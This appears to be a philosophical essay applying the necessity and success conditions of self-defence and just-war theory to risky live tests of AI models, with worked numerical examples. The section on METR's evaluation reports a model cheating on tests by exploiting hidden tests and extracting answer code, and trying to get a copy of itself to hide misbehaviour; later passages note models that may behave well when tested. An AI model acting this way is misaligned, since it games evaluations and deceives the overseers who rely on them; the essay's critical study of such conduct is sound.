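Lazar leaves open when evidence counts as available. That question matters more for developers than for people under attack, who have seconds to act and no time to look for evidence. A developer has weeks to ask whether somebody already runs a suitable closed network, and if it never asks, it shouldn't benefit from not knowing. But the safer option must be one the developer could use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an expert karate chop might stop an attacker harmlessly, but this doesn't make force unnecessary for a victim who doesn't know karate. Similarly,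 a small testing company may be unable to build a convincing imitation of a hospital's network. It can still decline to run the live test, though, while a person under attack has no comparable option.

### How necessity differs from proportionality

Proportionality compares an act with doing nothing, and necessity compares it with other ways of averting the same harm. McMahan points out in *Proportionate Defense* that if an act is proportionate but unnecessary, there must be a better way to avert the harm. If it is necessary but disproportionate, the victim has to put up with the harm, because nothing she could permissibly do would avert it.

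An act can be necessary for survival, in the everyday sense, and still be wrong, as an English murder case of 1884 shows. Two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, killed and ate the cabin boy. According to *In Defence of Necessity* (Uniacke, 2023), the jury accepted that the sailors would otherwise have died before anyone rescued them, but the court denied that killing the boy was the lesser evil.

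On Lazar's account, the killing would fail both conditions, because his version of necessity covers every available option, including doing no harm. Suppose there are one harmless option and three harmful ones. Proportionality compares each harmful option with the harmless one, which takes three comparisons. Necessity compares every pair of options, which takes six, including those three. An act that meets the necessity condition is therefore also proportionate.

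The exception is when no option is proportionate. Lazar imagines a man whose attacker is about to break his wrist and whose foot is on a pressure pad. If he leaves his foot there, a dart kills the attacker, and if he lifts it, another dart puts the attacker in hospital for a year. Lifting his foot is better, but a year in hospital is too much harm to inflict to save a wrist, so he can justify it only as the lesser evil. Developers are seldom in this position, because they can nearly always cancel the test.

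Philosophers also disagree about whether the two conditions are separate. Hurka (2008), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, treats necessity as a comparative version of proportionality. On his account, war is a last resort only if its benefits minus its harms exceed those of every alternative. Uniacke thinks merging the conditions hides a useful distinction. Suppose children are suffering from the heat in a locked car, and you can smash the window with a screwdriver or with somebody's valuable antique war club. Whether the screwdriver will break toughened glass in time is mainly a matter of prediction, while whether saving the children is worth damaging the club is a matter of value. If there were also a brick that would work, using the club would be unnecessary, though still proportionate.

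Her distinction is worth keeping even if the final comparison combines both kinds of judgement, as it does for Lazar. Engineers are well placed to predict how many faults a closed test will miss, but they have no special authority to decide how much a stranger's safety is worth.

### The condition as a formula

Let R be the risky test and S a safer one. For each of them, let *h* be the expected harm to bystanders and *a* the expected harm the test averts. Let *w* be the number of units of harm the developer must avert to justify one unit of harm to a bystander. R passes against S only if

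w(h_R − h_S) ≤ a_R − a_S

The left side is the extra harm R risks, weighted because it falls on bystanders, and the right side is the extra harm R averts. R has to meet this condition against every safer option. One of these is to run no test, for which *h* and *a* are both zero, so the condition becomes the proportionality comparison.

Lazar builds the moral weights into his numbers from the start, whereas this formula keeps *w* separate so that people can see and debate it. The formula is also more rigid, because a fixed *w* implies that twice the harm always needs exactly twice the benefit, while Lazar leaves the trade-off to judgement. A fixed *w* seems reasonable for modest harms but is less convincing when the worst outcome is death, or damage that nobody can stop.

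Nobody has derived a value for *w*, though the literature gives some idea of the range. A lesser-evil justification needs a substantial surplus of good, so a ratio barely above 1 is too low. Hurka reports that moral theories that forbid most direct harm may permit killing an innocent person only to save a hundred or a thousand others. But he thinks that harm weighs less in just war theory when people foresee it but don't intend it, and he suggests that such harm should count for somewhat more than an equal benefit. The damage from a live test is usually of this kind, since the developer doesn't want to break into a clinic.

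The value of *w* should also depend on whom the test protects. It should go up if they are customers who knew something about the product's risks, because a stranger who never chose to use the product has a stronger claim than they do. If they are patients whose hospital chose the product for them, they are bystanders too, and their claim is closer to the stranger's.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a model in use has a fault that does 1 unit of harm a month and will continue for 20 months unless the developer finds it, in which case the developer repairs it immediately. The riskier test, R, gives a result immediately and has a 0.9 chance of finding the fault, so it averts 0.9 × 20 = 18 units of harm on average. The slower, safer test, S, takes three months, during which the fault does 3 units of harm, and then has a 0.8 chance of finding it, so it averts 0.8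 × 17 = 13.6 units on average.

| Option | Harm to bystanders (h) | Harm averted (a) |
|---|---|---|
| R: risky test now | 2 | 18 |
| S: safe test, result in three months | 0.1 | 13.6 |
| Suspend the model while S runs | 0.1 | 16.6 |

R risks 1.9 more units of harm than S and averts 4.4 more. At *w* = 2, the weighted extra harm is 3.8, which is less than 4.4, so R passes. At *w* = 3, it is 5.7, so R fails. The result changes at a weight of about 2.3. It would be hard to persuade anyone that the right weight is 2 rather than 3, so two careful people could agree on every prediction and still disagree about whether to run the test.

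Compared with no test, R is proportionate at both weights. It averts 18 units and risks 2, so it passes as long as *w* is no more than 9. At the ratio of ten that Saunders suggested, it would fail even this comparison. A developer that compares its test only with doing nothing will think it has a comfortable margin, even though S would provide most of the benefit with a twentieth of the harm.

Suppose the developer can suspend the model for the three months that S takes. Suspension prevents the 3 units of harm that the fault would have done in that time, and S then averts 13.6 of the remaining 17, for a total of 16.6. R now averts only 1.4 more units than suspension followed by S and still risks 1.9 more, so it fails even at *w* = 1, when harm to a bystander counts no more than harm to anyone else.

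About 2.7 of R's original advantage of 4.4 came from finding the fault three months earlier, and the other 1.7 came from R's better chance of finding the fault at all. Suspending the model more than cancels the 2.7, because a suspended model does no harm during those three months, while R leaves a 1 in 10 chance that the fault goes on doing harm.

Suspending the model also does harm, because the model presumably helps people when it gets doses right. If people would lose at least 0.5 unit over three months without it, R passes again at *w* = 1. At *w* = 2, the loss would have to be at least 2.4 units. Both thresholds are fairly small compared with the 20 units at stake, so the developer needs a serious estimate of what people would lose without the model.

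The example also assumes that the developer knows the fault exists. Often the developer only suspects one, so the harm it can expect to avert shrinks in proportion to its confidence, while the risk to bystanders stays the same. Leaving suspension aside, R at *w* = 2 requires the developer to be at least 86% sure that the fault exists (3.8 / 4.4 ≈ 0.86).

Lazar similarly argues that soldiers' doubts make necessity harder to satisfy. Somebody fighting off a murderer can see the threat, knows who is behind it, and knows that stopping him will end it. A soldier often can't tell whether the threat is unjustified, whether the people he shoots have lost their rights, or whether one more death will help win the war. The developer's doubts are closer to the soldier's, and the developer is worse placed in one respect, because it knows that the bystanders have done nothing to lose their rights.

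### Which alternatives count

Adding the third option to the comparison made R fail, although R had not changed. The developer's choice of alternatives can therefore matter more than the accuracy of its numbers. A developer whose memo lists only R and S may describe both honestly and still reach the wrong answer.

Suspending the model is an alternative to R and S if the developer's aim is to protect patients. The developer could try to exclude suspension by describing the aim as finding the fault, which suspension does nothing to achieve. But protecting patients is the better description, because the harm to them was the reason for exposing anybody to the test. Uniacke makes the same point about the runaway trolley. You can't justify diverting it if there is an emergency brake you haven't pulled.

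It is less clear how far the comparison should extend. McMahan and Hurka confine it to other ways of achieving the same end. In Hurka's example, the United States might have done more good by spending the money for the 1991 Gulf War on aid to Africa, but he doesn't think this bears on whether the war was a last resort. Other philosophers want a wider comparison, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In one of their cases, two trolleys are each heading for five people, and you have time to divert only one. You can send the first down a track where it will kill a workman, or the second down an empty track. Killing the workman is necessary to save the first five people, but not to save any five people, and most of us would say you must divert the second trolley.

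On the wider view, R could be unnecessary because the same engineers could spend the week repairing a different fault, preventing as much harm without putting outsiders at risk. This argument is persuasive when the other job is just as urgent and the team has to choose between them. Applying it as a general rule would be unmanageable, since a developer could never list every good thing it might do instead. It can reasonably be limited to every way the developer has of protecting the same patients, such as warning hospitals, switching off the dosing function while leaving the rest of the model running, or having a pharmacist check each dose until the safe test is finished. Each of these might be much less disruptive than a full suspension.

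The developer can also wait for a while and then reconsider. Uniacke describes someone with an expired driving licence who has called an ambulance for a badly injured person and must decide how long to wait before driving the person to hospital himself. The developer could similarly start S, look at the early results after a month, and reconsider R then.

Some losses from suspending the model should count for more than others. If hospitals lose a tool that catches mistakes, patients suffer, and that harm clearly counts. It is less clear that the developer's lost revenue should. Hurka argues that boosting the economy can't make a disproportionate war proportionate, though he does count economic benefits that come from achieving the war's just aim rather than from the means of pursuing it. By analogy, revenue from keeping the model on sale during the test shouldn't count, because it doesn't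 come from finding the fault. A small firm might reply that suspension would bankrupt it, and that bankruptcy would harm its staff, not merely deprive them of a benefit. That harm deserves some weight, but the firm would be asking strangers to bear a risk so that it could survive a fault in its own product.

### When the developer created the need

The patients in the example are in danger because the developer released a faulty model. If the developer says it had to run the risky test to protect them, it is relying on an emergency it helped create.

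Criminal law has a defence, called necessity or choice of evils, for people who break the law to prevent something worse. The commentary on Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Choice of evils* (1972) gives the example of driving at night without proper lights to fetch help for a fire. The statute requires the harm being avoided to be imminent and greater than the harm the broken law is meant to prevent. Uniacke points out that someone who drives an injured person to hospital on an expired licence has no defence if a competent licensed driver was there. International law is stricter about alternatives. Under the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state that breaks an obligation can plead necessity only if its act was "the only way" to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. A developer held to that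 standard could hardly ever plead necessity when a slower test would probably have worked.

Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, examines what happens when the person who pleads necessity caused the emergency. In his example, a camper's defective muffler starts a forest fire. The driver burns a firebreak to limit the damage, and prosecutors charge him with arson for the firebreak. Under Colorado's statute at the time, he had no defence, because the emergency had to arise "through no conduct of the actor". That wording would exclude even a driver who could not have known about the defect.

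Under the Model Penal Code, a model statute for American states, a driver who carelessly caused the emergency keeps the defence against charges that require intent, but loses it against charges for which carelessness is enough. He is not guilty of deliberately burning the firebreak, but he may be guilty of a crime of negligence or recklessness. Hawaii's statute has nearly the same rule. For the same kinds of charge, it also takes the defence away from someone who was careless in judging whether the act was necessary. That provision would be the bigger problem for a developer that never considered suspension.

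Robinson finds two gaps in the Code's rule. It doesn't specify what the driver must have been careless about, though neglecting a muffler is very different from ignoring a known danger to a town. It also covers only recklessness and negligence, so someone who started the fire on purpose would seem to keep the defence that a careless person loses. Moreover, the Code is only a model for legislatures. Hoffheimer reports in *Codifying Necessity* that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any general necessity defence, and that those with one restrict it heavily. So the Code can help us think about developers, but we can't infer much from it about how a court would treat them.

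Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, reports that the law usually denies the defence to people who contrive the conditions for it, but that most legal theorists favour a third approach, which is to grant the defence and punish the contriving. Alexander (2012), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, explains that this isn't contradictory because we can judge each of a person's acts separately. Someone can be to blame for causing a fire but not for later burning a firebreak to contain it.

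This seems the right way to treat developers. Once the forest is burning, we want the driver to burn the firebreak because the people in the town need it and didn't cause the fire. We would be much less willing to let him burn somebody else's trees if the fire threatened only his own camper. Patients whose hospital uses a faulty model have the same claim to protection as the townspeople, whoever created the fault. If R is the best remaining way to protect them, the developer should run it. The developer still owes what it owed for the original release, and anyone the test harms also has a claim to compensation.

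A developer may also lack a safer option because it discarded one or failed to prepare one. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man could stop his attacker with a Taser but destroys it, and can then save himself only by shooting. Daniel Schwartz thinks that if this shooting is unnecessary, then so is a shooting by someone who expected the attack and deliberately left his Taser at home. A developer that spent months training a model to find security flaws knew that it would need somewhere safe to test it. If it built nothing in that time, the lack of a closed network is a poor excuse for using the open internet. The excuse is better if a closed network would have been extremely expensive, because nobody has to keep every option open at any price.

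Jonas Haeg, whom the encyclopedia also discusses, would ignore such past choices when the person posing the threat is to blame for it. When that person is blameless, he thinks the choices make the defence harder to justify but don't rule it out. Bystanders to a test threaten nobody, so the developer's past choices should count at least as much in their case. One way to apply this is to require a higher *w* from a developer that could have had a safe test ready and chose not to.

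Another problem is that the 18 units R supposedly averts come from comparing R with leaving a faulty model in use. If the developer knows about the fault, leaving the model in use may itself be wrong. Hurka imagines a nation that plans an immensely destructive war for a trivial cause and would otherwise start an even worse war for no good cause. The worse war can't make the first one proportionate, so Hurka compares a war only with morally permitted alternatives. McMahan rejects the baseline Hurka chooses, but he agrees that a state can't justify an intervention by comparing it with a genocide that the state itself would otherwise commit.

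If the developer must suspend the model anyway, it can't count preventing further harm as a benefit of R, because it had no right to keep causing that harm. R's only benefit is then that the model returns to service sooner. This could still be valuable if the model helps many more patients than it hurts, but the developer would have to justify the test on that basis.

A developer that hasn't released its model has an even weaker case for the riskier test, because no patient is getting a wrong dose yet and the developer can prevent all of the harm from release by not releasing. It may argue that a rival will release something worse in the meantime, but it needs separate evidence for that claim.

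### Whose burdens does the European test weigh?

European Union law has a necessity condition too, as part of a test called proportionality. In this broader sense of the word, a measure must be suitable for its aim, necessary to achieve it and balanced, meaning that its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to evaluations that regulators may require under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2025, the Act has obliged developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the systemic risks their models pose. The paper's two lead authors work at the European AI Office but write in a personal capacity.

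For them, a suitable evaluation must be realistic, sensitive enough to detect changes in a model's performance, specific to the risk in question and scientifically rigorous. It is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome. Like the usual account of self-defence that Lazar criticises, this condition compares burdens only between equally effective options. The balancing step largely corrects for this by letting the regulator choose a somewhat less effective evaluation that is much easier to run when the most effective one is far too burdensome.

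The burdens they weigh fall mainly on the developer. These burdens include interference with its business and infrastructure, and the computing power, time and staff needed to build and run the evaluation. They mention users only because testing might disrupt the service, and they leave out people whom the evaluation itself might harm.

The principle counts only the burdens on the company because its purpose is to limit what a regulator may demand. The three hacking evaluations in the paper's case study also run in controlled environments, where bystanders should be safe. But it would be a mistake to apply the principle unchanged to a choice between a live test and a simulated one. The live test would score well on realism, and the developer could start it immediately on existing machines. The closed network would look more burdensome because it takes three months and a lot of engineering.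 Because the calculation leaves out harm to the clinics, it could find the live test "necessary" for using real systems, even though that is what puts the clinics at risk. Adding the weighted harm to bystanders to the list of burdens would correct this.

Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with cheap, simple evaluations and moving to demanding ones only if the first results are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk. In the case study, the cheapest of the three hacking evaluations, HonestCyberEval, points the model to the specific sections of code that contain the flaws. Success is only weak evidence of danger, because real attackers get no such help. But a model that clearly fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in real conditions. A developer could use an easy closed test in the same way. If the model can't break into a mock clinic even when told where the weakness is, there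 is very little reason to test it near real clinics.

They also say that regulators weighing a burden should consider how far the developer's constraints are "self-inflicted". This is again the problem of self-created necessity, which applies to time as much as to money. If a developer has announced a launch for next month, a safe test that takes three months is a problem mainly because of that announcement, and the developer can move the date.

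## How likely must the test be to succeed, and at what?

In the hospital example, the risky test R averts 18 units of harm because the developer finds the fault and repairs it immediately. A real developer may misread the result, ignore it or attempt a repair that doesn't work. These failures reduce the benefit of the test but not the risk to bystanders. So how much risk a test can justify depends on its chance of success and on what we count as success.

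### Hopeless resistance

The philosopher Daniel Statman named the success condition in 2008. In his version, harming an attacker is justified as self-defence only if the defence succeeds. A victim who tries and fails nearly always has an excuse, but not a justification. Statman thinks this follows from the necessity condition, because for an act to be a last resort, "it must first be a resort" (quoted in Steinhoff 2015, *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*).

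Victims who cannot win are a problem for the success condition. Statman imagines a woman who faces five rapists with only two bullets in her gun. Shooting two of the men probably won't drive the others away, and it may make them crueller. The condition implies that she ought to surrender, which hardly anyone can accept.

Statman's solution is that an attack also threatens the victim's honour. Even if she cannot save her body or her life, she defends her honour by fighting back, so her resistance still succeeds at something. In *Honorable Survivors*, Blake Hereth reports Joseph Bowen's objection that this would justify too much defensive harm. Hereth also considers a version in which the victim keeps her honour whether or not she resists. On that version, her resistance fails the necessity condition because she could have kept her honour without hurting anybody.

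In *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success* (2014), Suzanne Uniacke requires a reasonable prospect of success for wars, but defends the common view that a person may fight an attacker even if the odds are poor. She traces the stricter rule for war to the nature of political authority. She still sets a minimum for individuals. In a passage quoted in Husak's *The Vindication of Good Over Evil* (2018), she says that someone can't justify force as self-defence if he doesn't believe it can fend off the threat to any extent. Husak disagrees, and thinks a dying victim may scratch her killer's arm even if she knows it will achieve nothing. He adds that real victims are never so certain, and he doubts that anyone would tell a victim to hold back if she gave the scratch a 1% chance of preventing some harm.

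Steinhoff denies that necessity implies any substantial success condition. In his example, a man has thrown Sally to the ground and wants his knife to enter her chest exactly 20 seconds later. She grips his wrist with all her strength, and he pushes just hard enough to stay on schedule. Her resistance neither delays nor reduces the harm, but it would be very odd to say she isn't defending herself. Steinhoff takes self-defence to be resistance to an attack, and thinks a victim has a right to resist whether or not it does any good. His definition in *What Is Self-Defense?* (2014) covers acts of a type that usually works as resistance, even if a particular act doesn't. He also thinks the woman with two bullets does succeed, because the two men she shoots can no longer rape her.

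### Why honour is no help to a tester

Steinhoff is persuasive about Sally, but only because the person Sally hurts is her attacker, who has lost his right not to be hurt. Suppose instead that Sally could resist only by firing a shot that had no chance of saving her and might kill a neighbour through the wall. Her right to resist the attacker doesn't give her a right to endanger the neighbour, who doesn't have to risk his life for her honour. The clinics in a live test are in the same position as the neighbour.

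Steinhoff in effect requires a lesser-evil justification for harming people who have done nothing wrong. In his example, a man has a heart attack outside a closed pharmacy, and Pauline smashes the window to get the drug that will save him. If she knew the pharmacy didn't stock the drug, she would not have this justification for breaking the window. A developer that puts bystanders at risk needs the same kind of justification, so it needs a prospect of success even if Sally doesn't.

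War is a closer comparison than self-defence, because a government makes the decision and other people suffer much of the harm. In *Against the Odds*, Lang (2024) admits that requiring a reasonable prospect of success can look like siding with bullies, since the stronger the aggressor is, the harder it is to justify fighting back. He still sees sense in the requirement. Soldiers fight under orders and civilians die too, and their government shouldn't sacrifice their lives for nothing. A developer has far less authority over clinics than a government has over its army, so we should require at least as good a prospect of success from the developer.

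Companies also have something like honour to defend. A developer might run an alarming live test to show that it takes safety seriously, with no plan for using the result. This could greatly improve its reputation, but strangers shouldn't have to risk their patients' records for that.

### What a test has to achieve

A test succeeds if its result changes a decision in a way that prevents harm. OpenAI reportedly made this kind of decision when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. A benchmark score alone isn't enough, and neither is a changed decision if the change makes things worse, as when a false alarm leads hospitals to drop a tool that was catching mistakes.

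Decision theorists call the benefit of a test the value of information. It is the loss you would expect if you decided without the result, minus the loss you would expect if you could see the result first.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model can break into hospital networks by itself. It can release the model now or hold it back while it builds stronger safeguards. Holding it back does 20 units of harm, because people who need the model go without it. Both numbers are invented.

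| Decision | Loss if the model can break in (30%) | Loss if it can't (70%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Hold back | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Without a test, the developer should hold the model back and accept a loss of 20. With a perfect test, it would hold the model back only if the model were dangerous, for an expected loss of 0.3 × 20 = 6. The information is therefore worth 14. If the test puts bystanders at risk, the weighted harm must not exceed 14.

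Now suppose the developer has promised its investors a launch and will release the model regardless of the test result. Its expected loss is 30 with or without the test, so even a perfect test is worth nothing and cannot justify any risk to bystanders.

A weak test can also be worth nothing to a developer that is fully willing to act on the result. Suppose the test detects the dangerous ability only 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 30% to about 23%. Releasing the model then has an expected loss of 23, which is still worse than holding it back. The developer would hold the model back after either result, so it gains nothing from the information. In this example, a test needs to detect the ability at least 42% of the time to have any value. A test that detects it 90% of the time is worth 11.6 units.

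A clinic exposed to the risks of a test could fairly ask who will act on the result, and how. It might be the developer, a regulator, or a hospital choosing which model to buy, but regulators and hospitals can act only if they see the result. Scientists may object that nobody can list every use of a discovery in advance, and that research would suffer if they had to. That is a good reason not to require a list before every experiment in a closed laboratory, but it does little to justify exposing a clinic to risk.

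### From a fault to a repair

Several things have to go right between running a test and preventing harm. For a model with a dangerous fault, we can put a probability on each step, assuming that the earlier ones went well:

- the test detects the fault (0.9)
- the testers interpret the result correctly (0.8)
- somebody with the power to act does so (0.5)
- the action works (0.7)

The chance that all four happen is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 0.25, so a test that finds the fault nine times out of ten prevents the harm about one time in four. These numbers are invented too, but none is an especially pessimistic estimate.

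The hospital example assumed that the developer always acted correctly, both in R and in the slower, safer test S. If we multiply their benefits by the other three probabilities (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28), R averts about 5 units of harm instead of 18, and S averts 3.8 instead of 13.6. R's advantage falls from 4.4 units to 1.2, but it still risks 1.9 more units of harm to bystanders than S does. R therefore now fails the necessity condition even if harm to a bystander counts no more than harm to anyone else. Compared with no test at all, R used to pass if harm to a bystander counted up to 9 times as much as other harm, and now it passes only up to about 2.5 times.

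Detection, the first step, is already the strongest of the four here. Developers tend to defend live tests by pointing to it, because realism helps a test detect faults, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 would raise the overall chance of success only from 0.25 to 0.28. Raising the chance of action from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise the overall chance to 0.45. The developer could do that without putting anyone at risk, by writing down before the test which results will stop the launch and giving someone outside the product team the power to enforce this.

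Such a commitment helps the safe test as well as the risky one, so it doesn't by itself show that the risky one is unnecessary. It makes better detection more valuable, because more of the faults get repaired. R would pass again if harm to bystanders were given its ordinary weight and the chance of action were at least 77%. If that harm were given double weight, R would fail even if action were certain, because misreadings and failed repairs would still reduce its advantage too much.

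Lang takes a "reasonable" prospect to mean one that isn't very low, but he gives no figure, so it's unclear whether a 25% chance is enough. Lazar's objections to thresholds apply here too. A 25% chance of preventing a disaster could justify a slight risk to a clinic, while a 90% chance of preventing a nuisance might not. The formula for necessity already accounts for this, because a lower chance of success reduces the harm the test is expected to avert.

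Uniacke's warning against merging distinct conditions applies here too, although this might seem to make a separate success condition redundant. There are two practical reasons to keep the condition separate. First, a developer that has to state its chance of success must first say what it is trying to achieve, which a single total for "harm averted" can obscure. Second, a separate condition protects bystanders from arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss, which Häggström also distrusts. A developer could claim that its live test has a one-in-a-million chance of saving humanity, and that this outweighs the harm from almost any break-in. Nobody can check such a claim, and we can reject it without settling the decision theory.

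### METR's three answers

A test can fail at the second step even with skilled and careful testers. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested using the same basic software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measurement depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

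| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left it with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more.

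These numbers would not help with a decision that depended on whether the model could do two days' work or two months' work. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion may well be right, but METR could have reached it without the time horizon.

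The cheating was a useful finding, but it wasn't what the exercise was meant to measure. A developer that wants to run a test that puts bystanders at risk can't rely on learning something interesting by accident. METR's post describes no danger to outsiders, so the main loss from an inconclusive result was time and money. If the same test had put clinics at risk, its organisers would have needed to ask beforehand how they would score a model that cheats.

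The third step also looks uncertain in this case, because a developer that can keep a bad result private can prevent others from acting on it. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to review and approve the post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

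### When a test finds nothing

A test can succeed even if it finds no fault, depending on what the developer would have done without it. In the hospital network example, the developer was already going to hold its model back, so a bad result would not change its plan. The whole value of the perfect test, 14 units, comes from the 70% of cases in which it finds nothing and the developer can safely release the model.

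If the developer had initially put the chance that the model was dangerous at 10%, it would have planned to release the model, with an expected loss of 10. A perfect test would reduce that loss to 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the test would be worth 8 units. All of this value would come from the bad result, because a clean result would leave the plan unchanged.

A test is better judged by its prospects beforehand than by its result, since nobody would need to run one if they already knew the result. On Statman's strict version, the second developer's test would be unjustified whenever it came back clean, because it prevented nothing. That would be harsh, even though the developer would have an excuse. If we judge by prospects, the justification depends on whether the developer would really have stopped the release after a bad result. The best evidence of that is a commitment made in advance or a record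 of having stopped before.

The first developer faces a different objection, because a clean result helps only by allowing an earlier release. An earlier release counts as preventing harm if patients suffer while waiting for the model. If the 20 units are mostly lost revenue, little would justify the risk to bystanders, whatever the test result.

The test must also find faults if the model has them. It may miss them because it is too easy, or because the model recognises it as a test and behaves well. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's faults, such as cheating and concealing misbehaviour, somewhat reassuring because they were so easy to see. OpenAI had reported, for example, incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch and report such faults, it would probably catch worse ones too. But METR says it could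 become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to hide them.

This reasoning is sensible, but it makes clean results hard to use. If visible faults are reassuring and their absence is worrying, a developer could justify proceeding when faults appear and running more tests when none do. Testers can reduce this problem by checking that their method works. For example, they could plant a fault in a model and see whether colleagues who don't know about it can find it. METR thinks that ruling out hidden misbehaviour takes deep access to a developer's internal systems, which testers don't get in an ordinary evaluation before launch. A live test doesn't provide that access either, however much risk it imposes on outsiders.

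### Accidents as warnings

Persuading other people is the hardest purpose to achieve, because someone else makes the decision that has to change. Someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous may believe that governments will do nothing until it visibly hurts people, and if so, an accident could be useful in getting them to act.

Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne develop this idea in *AI Survival Stories*. One way they think humanity might survive AI is a worldwide ban on research that makes AI more capable, and they consider accidents among the most plausible routes to it. Small accidents are likely to happen but unlikely to convince anyone that a ban is needed, while larger ones are likely to convince people but unlikely to happen. The accident must also clearly be the fault of an AI system and be hard to dismiss as a defect that engineers can fix. They cite the Hindenburg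 disaster, which ended the development of airships, and the Three Mile Island meltdown, which greatly hindered the building of American nuclear plants although it injured nobody. They admit that many accidents have no such effect. For example, cars remain legal although they kill over a million people a year.

Their main argument is a story in which a safety measure stops a powerful AI system from destroying a small city. Since the city survives, nobody intervenes, and companies go on to build a system that gets past the safety measure and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, a ban might have saved everyone else. The three philosophers don't conclude that we should allow such disasters, because preventing a particular accident may hardly affect the chance of a ban. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means using an accident or a near miss to push for a ban.

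A related argument, from Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne in *AI Safety*, concerns a rock climber who is certain to fall. Giving her chalk for her hands would be a mistake, they point out, because she would only fall from higher up. Similarly, if an AI system is certain to fail at some point, safety measures that postpone the first failure may make it worse. A developer could use this argument to defend a risky test, saying that a small accident now is better than a big one later. But the argument applies only if failure is certain and later failures are worse, and the developer would also have to show that a small accident makes the big one less likely. It is also hard to see why the developer would need to put other people at risk to learn from a failure when it could run a safer test.

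Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to greatly increase the risk of serious harm for a distant goal that may never be reached and may not be needed. They also doubt that allowing an accident would help achieve it. People who profit from AI can describe a small accident as a glitch, while a very large one may come too late. The most dangerous systems might give no warning if they behave well until they are powerful enough not to need to. Campaigners who did nothing to prevent an accident will have little credibility when they try to use it.

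The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh considers a regulator who enforces safety rules loosely in the hope that an accident will win support for a ban. The regulator seems to use the victims as a mere means to other people's safety. This objection wouldn't apply if the regulator had relaxed the rules to promote economic growth, without intending an accident, at least for those who think intending harm is worse than foreseeing it. But then humanity's survival would depend largely on luck.

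In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that their proposal, accident leveraging, doesn't support causing accidents. They also deny that it supports allowing them in the sense that matters morally, even if it makes them more likely. Everyone allows accidents in a loose sense, because nobody does everything possible to prevent them. In the moral sense, they write, someone typically allows an accident if they know they could have prevented it and others would ordinarily expect them to help.

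That is a reasonable defence of a researcher who works on preparing for accidents instead of preventing them. It is less convincing about regulation. Their original paper suggests that supporters of leveraging may have reason to prefer punishing developers after an accident to requiring a licence beforehand, partly because punishment prevents fewer accidents. A regulator who chose punishment for that reason would be close to the one Vredenburgh describes. The defence does not excuse a developer, because everyone expects a developer to prevent accidents in its own tests, and it often knows how.

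### Causing, allowing or using an accident

Causing an accident means running a test in order to hurt somebody so that others take notice. The developer intends harm to bystanders, which should count for more than harm it merely foresees. Causing an accident also fails the necessity condition. Cappelen and his co-authors accept that a near miss might be enough to bring about a ban, and a developer could also publish a simulated attack or demonstrate one to legislators on a closed network. These alternatives might persuade fewer people, but persuading the others would have to be worth the harm to the victims.

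The prospect of success is poor as well. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that people blame the AI system rather than its operators, a 0.4 chance that they think the problem can't easily be fixed, a 0.2 chance that the main governments then agree on a ban, and a 0.5 chance that the ban holds. Together these make about 0.024, or one chance in 40. If the public learned that the developer had planned the accident, the first of these chances would almost vanish, because people would quite rightly blame the developer. (The three philosophers also mention that somebody might fake an accident. That could avoid the injuries, but it has the same weakness, and it asks governments to base a permanent policy on a lie.)

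A developer allows an accident when it knows about a danger, is able and expected to remove it, and leaves it alone. For example, it might notice that its test environment has an open route to the internet and decide to see what happens. Closing the route and disclosing publicly that it had been open would give much of the warning without the victims, so allowing the accident fails the necessity condition too. It hardly improves the prospect of success either, because investigators will ask who knew about the open route.

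Once an accident has happened, even a small chance of improving a decision justifies publishing an honest account of it. Publication puts almost nobody at further risk, provided the account doesn't expose the victims again or teach others how to repeat the attack. Those responsible for the accident arguably have a duty to publish, because the information came from harm the victims have already suffered.

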